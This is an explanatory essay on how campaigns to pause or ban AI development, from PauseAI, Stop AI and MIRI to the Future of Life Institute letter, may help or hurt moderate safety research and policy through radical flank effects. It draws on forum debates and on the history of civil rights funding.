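# How campaigns to pause AI affect moderate safety research and policy

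## What a radical flank is, and who wants AI halted

Several groups campaign for governments or companies to stop developing more capable artificial intelligence (AI), either temporarily or permanently. Many other people who work on the dangers of AI ask for less than a halt. They research ways to make AI systems safe, test models for dangerous abilities, write safety policies inside companies, or lobby for laws that require companies to report what they are doing. The two camps share many worries, including that AI could cause human extinction, and outsiders do not always tell them apart. Campaigns for a halt may therefore change how the public, politicians and funders treat people with more moderate aims.

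Sociologists call this kind of influence a radical flank effect. The radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands, tactics or language are more extreme than those of the rest, who are called the moderates. The effect is positive if the radicals increase the moderates' support, money or influence, and negative if they reduce it. It always involves a change in how someone outside the movement, such as a voter, donor or minister, sees the moderates.

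A change in how moderates fare counts as a radical flank effect only if the radicals caused it, and timing alone cannot establish that. Suppose donations to a safety research group double in a year of street protests. The protests may have pushed donors towards a group that looked sensible by comparison. Or a new AI model may have frightened both the donors and the protesters, in which case there was no flank effect.

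The phrase "radical flank" comes from the political scientist Jo Freeman, who used it in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975) for the more revolutionary women's groups, which could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. According to Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, she held that lesbian and socialist feminists increased the bargaining power of mainstream bodies such as the National Organization for Women. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined "radical flank effect" and in 1984 published a study of black American organisations, in which the moderate ones took in more outside money as radical ones emerged. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains that Haines was arguing against the common belief that black radicals had done the civil rights movement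 more harm than good.

### Demands, tactics and language

Chenoweth and Schock reviewed the research on social movements and on civil resistance and found scholars using "radical" for three different things:

- What a group asks for. Reform is more radical than the status quo, and revolution is more radical than reform.
- What a group does. A sit-in is more radical than lobbying, and violence is more radical than a sit-in.
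- How a group talks, and whether it will compromise. Violent language, an ideology that shuts others out and a refusal to bargain all count as radical.

Radical demands don't always come with radical tactics. Someone can ask for a revolution in a polite letter or block a road to get a speed limit. In a journal article, Freeman (1975) complained that the labels "reformist" and "radical" were useless for describing the women's groups she studied. Some "reformist" groups had platforms that would have made society unrecognizable, while "radical" groups spent most of their time on educational work. She added that individual members' answers to questions about abortion, marriage or childcare would not match the branch of the movement they belonged to.

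Chenoweth and Schock asked what difference an armed group made to a campaign. To keep demands out of the comparison, they looked only at campaigns that already wanted something drastic, such as independence or the fall of a government. Their results therefore cannot show what happens when a peaceful group asks for much more than other groups do, which is the more common situation in AI.

Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, ties radicalism to how legitimate a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to the relevant outsiders. The same march could therefore look extreme to a senator's staff and ordinary to people living next to a planned data centre.

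### The campaigns for a halt

The best-known demand for a halt is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit, published it on 22 March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a few staff members of DeepMind, one of the laboratories being asked to pause.

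The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, while AI development in general continued. Alongside the pause, they wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for technical safety research. Moderates ask for nearly all of these measures too, which makes the letter an awkward example of a radical flank. A legislator who supported audits after reading it may have found them mild next to a moratorium, or may simply have been persuaded by what the letter said about audits.

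PauseAI took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, as Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports. A separate organisation, PauseAI US, works under Holly Elmore. The group's short statement of its aim is that frontier AI development should halt globally in PauseAI's words "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". The long version is more demanding than it sounds. PauseAI (2024) wanted a treaty with the signature of every member state of the United Nations, and an international agency, like the one for atomic energy, to approve large training runs and the release of models. The limit would apply to any model that met one of these conditions:

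- more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training;
- an expectation that its abilities would exceed those of GPT-4.

PauseAI would let a developer exceed the limit only with a guarantee of safety, so if nobody ever learned how to guarantee safety, it would never allow such systems. Four months later, PauseAI's headline demand (2025) no longer used GPT-4 as the point of comparison and called for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems.

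The group's tactics are much tamer than this. Its protesters pledge to stay peaceful, obey every applicable law and cooperate with the police. PauseAI gives them a partly strategic reason: "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message". Its general code of conduct forbids threats in all its spaces, including online. Organisers are also thinking about reputation, and tell members to be "extra careful to not look crazy". In February 2026 PauseAI UK helped to run a conference inside the European Parliament, where the speakers included Brando Benifei, a principal architect of the European Union's AI Act.

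Stop AI grew out of a dispute over these limits. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience that would break the law. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out", and they started their own group in 2024. Stop AI has since removed both of them. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that is generally more intelligent than any one human. It also wants companies to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4. Its proposal starts with PauseAI's figure of 10^25 operations, but applies it to existing models and requires the destruction of any that exceed it. The proposal then lowers the cap to 10^12, ten trillion times less. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

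Stop AI's proposal includes a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a superhuman AI is impossible. PauseAI wants to buy time for safety research, but Stop AI thinks that research cannot succeed and calls AI safety "an illusion". People who accepted Stop AI's view would have no reason to fund the moderates' laboratories.

Stop AI's members stage sit-ins, block roads and barricade company entrances. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post by one of its organisers, announced a sit-in at OpenAI's office gate for 21 October that year and stressed that it would be peaceful. The group rules out violence and promises to condemn anyone who commits it, citing Erica Chenoweth's research on the success of nonviolent movements. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces the approach to the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Transformer,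 a newsletter on AI politics, calls Stop AI "the most radical of the groups" in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much older, dating from 2000. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI wants an international treaty for the reason given in that title. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, endangers everyone wherever it is built, a halt in one country is not enough. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher also argues that people might need a lot of time to work out how to develop AI safely. MIRI's demand is about as far from current policy as PauseAI's,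 and MIRI pursues it with books, talks and draft treaty text.

Stop the AI Race asks for much less. Its single demand, reproduced in Financial Express (2026), is that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". A company could make this promise and keep training new models, because nothing binds it until all its rivals agree. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has even answered "I think so" to a question about a collective pause. Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher who had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, led nearly 200 people past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 and a crowd of about 400 in July. The language at the protests was harsher than the demand. Marchers carried signs calling AI a weapon of mass destruction,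 and Trazzi led them in chanting expletives at the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Pull the Plug has the most drastic name but does not formally demand a halt. Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped to found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor for films, set it up in Britain in late 2025. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives its formal demand as legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, which might or might not vote for a ban. The group belongs on the list mainly because of its allies. In February 2026 it organised a London march with PauseAI that drew about 300 people at its peak, including illustrators worried about their livelihoods and people worried about extinction.

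| Campaign | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Signatures and policy recommendations |
| PauseAI | A global halt by treaty until frontier AI is safe and under democratic control | Lawful protest, meetings with legislators, conferences |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban, and destruction of existing general-purpose models | Sit-ins, roadblocks and barricades; no violence |
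| MIRI | A global treaty that bans large training runs and restricts research | Books, talks, treaty drafting |
| Stop the AI Race | A public promise to pause if every other major laboratory does so | Marches to company offices |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on the development of AI | Marches and public assemblies |

Only Stop AI is at the far end of both columns, demands and tactics. PauseAI makes a very large demand but uses tactics that any trade association could adopt, so if it harms moderates, the likely reason is its demand or how it describes the danger. Stop the AI Race is closer to the reverse, with a modest demand and rowdier tactics.

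### The moderates

UnHerd describes the traditional approach in AI safety as an insider's one, in which people work with laboratories, research centres and think tanks to influence safety procedures and government policy. The usual results are evaluations, company safety policies and reporting laws. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might, for instance, ask a model for help with making a biological weapon and judge whether the answers would really help somebody without training. Google DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, names levels of ability that could lead to severe harm and sets out how the company will test for them and what protections should follow. California's SB 53, a reporting law passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to notify the state of serious safety incidents.

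No clear line separates these measures from a halt. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others have recommended "if-then commitments", which take effect if a model turns out to have an ability agreed in advance to be too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends the idea to states. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. An evaluator can support that treaty and still be a moderate, and a PauseAI volunteer who thinks its condition has already been met can support it too.

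### Who counts as radical

Some campaigners for a halt reject the word "radical". They say that they put the risk of extinction no higher than the heads of the AI companies do, but that the companies press on regardless. They consider it radical to gamble with everyone's life for a vague promise of utopia, and common sense to want protection from that. PauseAI also cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans support a pause, which would make the demand unremarkable in much of the country, even if it is radical in Washington.

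This may well be right as a moral argument, and research on flank effects does not depend on its being wrong. "Radical" here describes only how far a demand is from current policy. No government currently has a general ban on companies training more capable models, so a demand for a halt is far from current policy, while a demand for incident reports is close to it. The label does not indicate who has judged the danger correctly, and it would no longer fit PauseAI if governments adopted a pause.

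### What could change for moderates

A flank effect could appear in public support for moderate measures, legislation, AI companies' behaviour, the attitudes of researchers who build and study AI systems, and funding for moderate organisations. These need not change in the same direction. A protest might please voters but irritate the machine learning researchers whose help evaluators need. It might also frighten a foundation into giving more to technical research while a bill fails in committee.

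Haines used money as his measure, counting income from outside sources such as churches, foundations, corporations and government. Chenoweth and Schock object that funding and attention are only means, and that earlier research often confused them with a movement's final success. Likewise, a larger budget for an AI evaluation group helps the group, but it makes AI safer only if the tests it pays for change what a company builds or releases.

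## How demands for a halt could help or hurt moderates

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause in AI development. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. The announcement, *Debate series* (2023), lists eleven people who had agreed to take part, including Holly Elmore, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

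Most of the posts were arguments about the policy itself. In a comment thread headed *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask*, one reader complained that the writers hardly considered whether campaigning for a pause would do good overall. A campaign could affect moderates in at least five ways, even if no government ever imposed a pause.

| Mechanism | Who reacts | Effect on moderates |
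|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Voters, legislators and donors who compare the groups | Helps |
| Association | People who don't tell the groups apart | Hurts |
| Widening what can be said in public | Politicians, journalists and experts | Helps if they take up the moderates' concerns |
| Threat of something stricter | AI companies | Helps if companies think a mild law would head off a halt |
| Opponents organising | Companies, investors and hostile politicians | Hurts |

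### Contrast and association

In *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, her post for the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, Elmore argues that campaigning for a pause makes work inside the system seem "more moderate and less controversial". Her argument relies on how a proposal looks next to a more demanding one. A legislator who has never thought much about AI might think a bill to make companies report safety incidents sounds like a lot of paperwork, but the bill would look mild if the legislator had just met protesters who want companies to stop training new models altogether.

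Elmore also argues from people's dislike of losing what they think they already have. If they regard ever more powerful AI as already on its way, any delay feels like a loss. A demand for a pause starts instead from a world without such AI, where a company has to earn permission to build it. Safety conditions then look like requirements for that permission.

Contrast helps moderates only if the audience hears about both groups and knows that they differ, which experimenters can arrange more easily than campaigners can. Someone who knows only that "AI safety activists" blocked a road may also dislike an AI safety researcher who later testifies. One contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* complained that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" make other AI safety advocates look less serious, and another asked for evidence.

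Elmore says people have told her many times that campaigners will alienate AI companies or upset relationships in Washington. She replies with an example from animal campaigning. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated an investment by Tyson Foods in a start-up growing meat without animals while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Tyson evidently distinguished between the two groups, but a large company knows exactly who is attacking it. A voter who sees ten seconds of a protest on the news may not know which group is behind it. Elmore also expects the association between campaigners and moderates to weaken as more people form their own opinions about AI.

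Contrast and association can happen in the same population at the same time. The numbers in this example are invented. A protest raises support for a reporting law by 4 percentage points among people who tell the groups apart, and lowers it by 8 points among people who don't. If *s* is the share who tell them apart, overall support changes by

4*s* − 8(1 − *s*) = 12*s* − 8 points.

The protest neither helps nor hurts the law when *s*, the share of people who tell the groups apart, is 2/3. The law loses 2 points if half the population tells them apart and gains 2.8 if nine in ten do. More generally, if contrast adds *c* points and association subtracts *a*, the share at which these effects cancel out is *a*/(*a* + *c*). Violence by a campaigner could raise *a*, and a moderate group that publicly disagreed with the protesters might raise *s*.

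Audiences also differ in how many people can tell moderates from groups that demand a halt. Committee staff who meet both every month probably can, but many voters may not, so a protest could help a moderate bill in committee while making it less popular with voters.

### Widening what can be said

Campaigners often talk about the Overton window, the range of ideas that a politician can support without seeming extreme. Someone has to be the first to say in public that AI might kill everyone. Once newspapers have reported the claim a few times and the people who made it have kept their jobs, a minister who privately shares the worry can mention it more safely. Unlike the contrast effect, this doesn't require anyone to compare moderates with the people demanding a halt.

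One commenter in the 2023 debate argued that asking for a pause signals that the speaker is extremely serious, and that it's hard to talk to the public about extinction without asking for one. If a scientist says AI may kill everyone but asks only for a new reporting form, listeners may reasonably doubt that she means it.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) claims that blunt talk of this kind has worked. His group, ControlAI, ignored warnings about "downside risks" and advice to stick to current issues. He says it briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence. If his count is right, many British politicians are willing to put their names to such concerns, but we can't tell from it whether they became any more willing to listen to moderates.

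Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, doubts that moderates will benefit even if campaigners widen the range of policies politicians will consider. *Press Play To Continue* responds to a 2026 bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht thinks a radical flank helps only if there are moderates who share its broad goals, and he finds none in this case. Democratic moderates attacked the bill within hours instead of proposing a milder version. He also expects any politician who borrows from the campaigners to take up the popular worry about jobs but not the concern about extinction.

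*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply, objects that campaigning for an international pause can raise awareness of the risks and support for policies that address them, including weaker versions of a pause. Leicht's own essay also seems to count against his claim that no friendly moderates exist, though he may be right about Congress. After rejecting a pause, he recommends safety reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits, and he admits that good policy always needs "overreaching solutions" to contrast with. His own moderate proposals could therefore benefit from campaigns for a pause.

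### The threat of something stricter

A company might accept a rule it dislikes to avoid a much worse one. Elmore again takes her example from animal campaigning. If a farming company refuses to make the welfare commitments that the Humane League wants, a more radical group such as Direct Action Everywhere may break in at night and film the animals, so the commitments look like the better option. Elmore thinks AI companies could end up in a similar position. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that companies would refuse it access. She wrote that with enough outside pressure, companies "might be begging" it to test their models.

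Again with invented numbers, suppose a company puts the cost of a mild reporting law at 5 and the cost of a halt at 100. It thinks the chance of a halt is *p* if the law fails and *q* if the law passes. Its expected cost is 100*p* without the law and 5 + 100*q* with it. The company gains from the law only if

100(*p* − *q*) > 5,

that is, if the law lowers the chance of a halt by more than 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance of a halt without the law and 2 per cent with it, the expected costs are 10 and 7, so the company should support the law.

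If the company initially puts the chance of a halt at 3 per cent, a law can lower that chance by at most 3 points, so the company should oppose the law. Moderates therefore gain no bargaining power from a halt campaign that nobody expects to succeed.

A campaign that frightens a company can also hurt moderates. The company may see a moderate law as a step towards a halt, perhaps because an agency that collects incident reports could later gain the power to stop training. If the law itself costs the company 5, a halt would cost it 100, and the law raises the chance of a halt from 10 to 15 per cent, then the law raises the company's expected cost from 10 to 20. The company will fight it much harder than if the law cost only 5.

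The bargain depends more on legislators than on campaigners. Stop AI wouldn't disband because a reporting law had passed, but a legislative committee might feel it had dealt with AI for now. Moderates can help by writing laws that clearly require only reporting, though a company may not believe that the next legislature will stop there.

### Opponents organising

Companies and investors who fear a halt can pay lobbyists, fund candidates and attack every AI safety bill, including the mild ones. They may do this even when they know that an evaluator doesn't want a halt, because they think any victory for AI safety brings one closer. It then helps them to tell legislators that all AI safety groups are the same, a tactic opponents have used in fights over AI laws.

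Elmore considers politicisation the biggest danger of public campaigning. In her "nightmare scenario", Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI", the phrase becomes associated with his party overnight, and his opponents begin to dislike all AI regulation. She thinks AI will become a partisan issue whether or not safety advocates campaign, and that a broad coalition is the best protection. The anonymous researcher in the 2023 debate had heard people assert that controversy was inevitable but had never seen a good argument for it. The researcher also feared deadlock, since governments can sometimes quietly pass measures that they couldn't pass under public scrutiny.

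Leicht expects politicians to define themselves against the halt campaign. "Condemning the pause" would be an easy way for a legislator to show that her own proposal isn't hostile to technology or growth. He presents this as a failure for campaigners, and it would be a failure for the pause itself. But if the legislator's own proposal is a reporting law, this is how contrast is supposed to help moderates. Moderates lose out only if she condemns the pause and proposes nothing.

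Some people think campaigners could ask for much the same thing less provocatively. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, points out that people who block new housing rarely say they oppose it. They ask for housing that is affordable, attractive and harmless to birds, which is hard to argue against. Demands that AI be safe and fair might likewise slow it down while giving opponents less to attack. A commenter replied that regulation is often weak and slow, and that a key benefit of campaigning for a pause is that it stigmatises the AI industry, so that it loses money, talent and status. That stigma would hurt moderates who work inside the companies.

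### The case that halt demands help

A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning argued on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that demands for a halt can help moderates. He described a "pincer movement" in which a radical flank "primes an audience for moderate persuasion". He said he campaigns because he believes what he is saying, not to create this effect, but that the effect makes him less worried about doing harm if he turns out to be wrong.

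Elmore argues that AI safety had used only half of the available methods, relying on insiders and neglecting the "outside game" of open letters, protests and public pressure. She adds that campaigning is cheap and draws on different skills from research, so it needn't take researchers away from their work. Public support would also, in her view, give politicians more power against the industry's lobbyists. She argues that if safety advocates stay quiet, the public will hear about AI mainly from the companies that sell it.

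The anonymous researcher accepts that this division of labour, which they call "good cop / bad cop", has worked for other causes, but expects it to work only where the right policy is fairly clear. Anyone can check whether a farm has got rid of its cages, but it's much harder for outsiders to judge alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, so pressure from outsiders may push companies in the wrong direction. Elmore answers complaints about vague demands by saying that campaigners supply the purpose of a law and legislatures write the details. That works for reporting laws, but a legislature can't produce good alignment research by passing a law.

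Another reader asked Elmore whether outside pressure had to be hostile. The reader guessed that the animal rights group PETA does more harm than good, and cited Martin Luther King as someone who condemned racism clearly without much hostility. Elmore replied that AI safety had tried so little public campaigning that even "the most bland advocacy" could move the Overton window. If so, campaigners can get much of the benefit of widening the debate without the behaviour most likely to hurt moderates by association. Stop AI's barricades would be harder to justify on these grounds than PauseAI's lawful marches.

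### The case that halt demands do harm

*Aim for Conditional Pauses*, a post by an anonymous researcher, supports targeted persuasion of AI companies, researchers and policymakers, but opposes creating public pressure for a pause. The researcher grants that public pressure has a "huge" advantage, in that more would get done, but worries that companies would put their effort into safety work that looks good to the public and, in the extreme case, replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations departments. This is a form of Goodhart's law, in which people who are rewarded for a measure of success work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to track.

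Governments could make the same mistake. The researcher imagines the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Legislators might then regulate it so heavily that companies switch to something worse, such as letting AI systems improve themselves.

The researcher's argument depends heavily on the belief that the best alignment work happens inside the companies. If the best work happened in universities, public pressure on companies would distort less of it. Elmore doubts that insiders get much in return for cooperating. She argues that AI companies don't need the safety community, and that people will never get most of the influence they hoped to gain by helping the companies.

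*Aim for Conditional Pauses* also predicted that the public would ask for an unconditional pause because a conditional one is too complicated for a slogan. The researcher preferred a pause triggered by tests. For instance, a company might have to stop when its model could do, with 80 per cent reliability, 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The company could resume once it showed that the danger was under control. This would let researchers study more powerful models before a pause, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing.

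Stop the AI Race has since marched for a conditional demand, so the prediction about slogans was too pessimistic. But the demand depends on what rival laboratories do, whereas the researcher wanted it to depend on test results.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that a pause itself would be harmful. Alignment researchers learn by trying their ideas on new models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them with nothing newer than GPT-4. She thinks the field did poor work before 2020, when it had no general-purpose models to study, and would do so again during a pause.

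Computer chips would keep improving during a pause. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power available for a given price doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause suddenly, companies could train far more powerful models all at once. Belrose thinks sudden jumps in ability cause almost all of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, because they leave no time to correct mistakes. She also expects research to move to countries that don't pause.

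David Manheim, another participant, replied in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that this was a "giant straw man", because nobody was proposing that a few countries stop for a while and then remove all limits. He wanted governments to monitor computing power and negotiate an international system that would allow only models shown to be safe. Belrose answered that she didn't believe such a system would ever appear, and that calling a pause a stop-gap wouldn't make it lead anywhere. She also worried about a global pause that worked, because enforcing it might require a world government. She put the risk of tyranny in that case at roughly 30 to 40 per cent, against a 1 to 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. Manheim thought an ordinary treaty with inspections might be enough, and pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which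 was mostly effective without producing a world dictatorship.

The harms Belrose describes would come only from an actual pause, so her argument isn't about a flank effect. It matters to moderates because a successful campaign could take away the new models their research depends on.

Leicht mainly fears a partial victory, in which politicians facing an election pass an American moratorium and leave the treaty for later, and development moves abroad. He thinks the groups that worry about jobs, wealth or the environment would decide what stayed in a bill, because they have more supporters than those that worry about extinction. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that the American security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this requires officials strong enough to delay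 a popular law but unwilling or unable to block it. He added that safety advocates could help to popularise an anti-AI movement that they can't steer and that discredits worries about extinction.

*Explaining the Joke*, a follow-up to a satirical post proposing that PauseAI and its opponents swap sides, collects several looser arguments that pause campaigns could backfire. For example, asking for a pause now might use up political capital needed for later regulation, or make people dismiss AI safety as alarmist before a real crisis. Both are possible, but the first assumes that political capital runs down with use, whereas campaigners expect a movement to recruit members and gain power by campaigning.

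### The case that only a halt will do

MIRI, Stop AI and many members of PauseAI ask for a halt mainly because they want one. For this reason, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that audits and reporting laws are not enough. A main purpose of these measures is to find out whether an AI system is too dangerous, but an auditor who finds such a system needs someone with the power to stop it. On this view, a flank effect has failed if it produces many reporting laws but no halt.

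Moderates may even make a halt less likely. A company with a published safety policy, a well-known safety team and outside evaluators looks responsible, so legislators may decide that it doesn't need to be stopped. Elmore makes a related complaint about safety researchers who work for AI companies. Most people wouldn't expect anyone to help build a technology they believed might kill everybody, so the public may conclude that the danger is small or that the researchers are insincere.

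This is a flank effect in reverse, with moderates changing how outsiders see the radicals. The aims of the two groups can conflict directly. In the invented example, the company accepts the mild law because the law lowers the chance of a halt by more than 5 points, which is a loss for anyone who thinks only a halt can prevent extinction.

Moderates answer that their work can make a halt easier to justify and enforce. An evaluation might produce the evidence that persuades a government to stop a training run, and monitoring of computing power is useful for a reporting law and essential for a ban. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that there's no time for this, and that three years have already gone to weak demands. So the disagreement is partly about how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

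How moderates talk about a halt also matters. One LessWrong commenter thought moderates would do themselves little harm by saying that a pause would be best but isn't politically possible, and that dismissing it even in theory narrows the Overton window for other proposals. Another thought such a statement would harm them, because opponents could quote it and accuse them of wanting to destroy America's lead in AI. *We're Not Ready*, a post on pausing and company safety policies, takes a cautious position between the two. Its author thinks some pauses would be bad, such as one that relied on unevenly enforced executive orders and let hardware and algorithms keep improving, but doesn't want to obstruct stronger action if enough people come to support it.

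### Shlegeris on working as a moderate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris gives a different argument for moderation, which is that working as a moderate improves a person's reasoning. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the danger from AI systems that may be working against their users. By moderates he mostly means people like himself who try to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, and by radicals he means people who advocate costly restrictions on AI development.

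Shlegeris thinks radicals feel less pressure to be accurate than moderates do because they address different audiences. He spends much of his time with company staff who know a lot about AI, notice when he bluffs, and attack weak steps in his arguments. He expects to change his mind as a result, and he can see whether they do what he asks. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to grab, and he thinks they often repeat slogans. He considers the effect "pretty big", but says it isn't a strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy. He is also enthusiastic about many radical projects.

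Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that moderates at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, had made badly wrong forecasts. He cited a median date of about 2050 for artificial general intelligence and a 5 per cent estimate of the risk of catastrophe. He thought people reach such numbers because they sound reasonable in polite company. Other commenters corrected some of his details, and he accepted the corrections. One pointed out that holding moderate beliefs is different from using moderate methods, and that Shlegeris had defended the methods. Yudkowsky's examples could still matter if people who spend their days with moderates drift towards moderate beliefs.

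Some commenters questioned whether company staff are a good audience for moderates. Staff can correct a moderate's mistakes about their models, but they share an interest in believing that their company does more good than harm. It's also hard for moderates to think badly of people they like and meet every week. Shlegeris had already agreed that contact with companies can make moderates too friendly to them.

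Another objection was that moderates look good at reasoning partly because they have chosen easier questions, such as how to get a company to adopt a cheap safeguard. Good feedback isn't enough reason to choose a field, since physicists get even better feedback than Shlegeris does and not everyone worried about AI should take up physics. Somebody has to work on harder questions, such as how to govern AI worldwide.

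The PauseAI volunteer who described the pincer movement disputed Shlegeris's picture of radicals. One of the group's campaigns was about specific testing commitments that it said Google DeepMind had broken, and the organisers had thought about how the company's staff would feel. But he admitted that he struggled to get the kind of two-way conversation with people at the leading laboratories that Shlegeris says radicals lack.

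Shlegeris's claim is about how a job affects the thinking of the person doing it. A flank effect is a change in how other people see moderates because of what radicals do, and it could be strong even if both groups reasoned equally well. Campaigning would produce both effects if it made radicals careless and the public then trusted moderates less by association.

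## What earlier movements show

Researchers have mostly looked for radical flank effects in movements older and much larger than the one against AI, such as the American civil rights movement, the campaign against fossil fuels, and uprisings against dictators. The radicals in those movements often used much harsher tactics or language than PauseAI does. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is a closer match, because its supporters used lawful means to ask two governments to stop building a technology.

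### Money for civil rights organisations

For his study of civil rights funding, Haines collected figures on outside income from 1952 to 1970 for seven organisations. Morgan lists them in the order Haines gave them, from most moderate to most radical:

1. the National Urban League;
2. the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP);
3. the Legal Defense and Educational Fund;
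4. the Southern Regional Council;
5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King;
6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE);
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 on. Income for the whole movement rose sharply in the 1960s, but CORE and SNCC, which were becoming more militant, took in less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. If donors had thought of all seven groups as one movement and turned against it, the moderates should have lost money too.

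Individuals, labour unions, clubs and foundations all gave money to civil rights groups, and the Ford Foundation became one of the big donors. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford preferred established organisations that worked in education and law, and its largest civil rights grants between 1965 and 1970 went to the National Urban League and the NAACP. The contrast effect would predict this, but a cautious foundation might have chosen the same two organisations in a decade with little unrest.

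Haines had to estimate or omit 46 per cent of the outside income, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any single year's total. The gaps are worst for King's organisation and CORE, which would not share all their financial records, and matter less for the most moderate groups. Morgan also questions Haines's choice of organisations. Haines argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made moderates more acceptable, but neither group is among the seven he studied.

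The timing also fits Haines's explanation poorly. The moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed and nine years before "Black Power" became a slogan, so something else must have started the rise. The Montgomery bus boycott had just ended in victory, and in 1957 the crisis over school integration in Little Rock was national news. Later, television viewers saw police attack peaceful marchers in Birmingham and Selma, and many may have donated out of sympathy. From 1964 the federal government was also paying outside organisations to run anti-poverty programmes, work that suited a group like the Urban League. Some of the moderates' new money may have come from donors who had given up on CORE and SNCC. Haines could fairly count that as a flank effect, but it would not have increased the movement's total funding.

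Funders can also make an organisation more moderate. Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder in an earlier period, helped turn the NAACP from fighting racial violence towards education. If donors in the 1960s did the same, some groups were moderate partly because of who funded them.

Haines made a similar argument about legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met old demands of the moderates. The argument fits the 1964 act fairly well, since President Kennedy proposed it a month after a riot in Birmingham. It fits the Voting Rights Act badly, because the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed it, and the Black Panthers did not exist until 1966.

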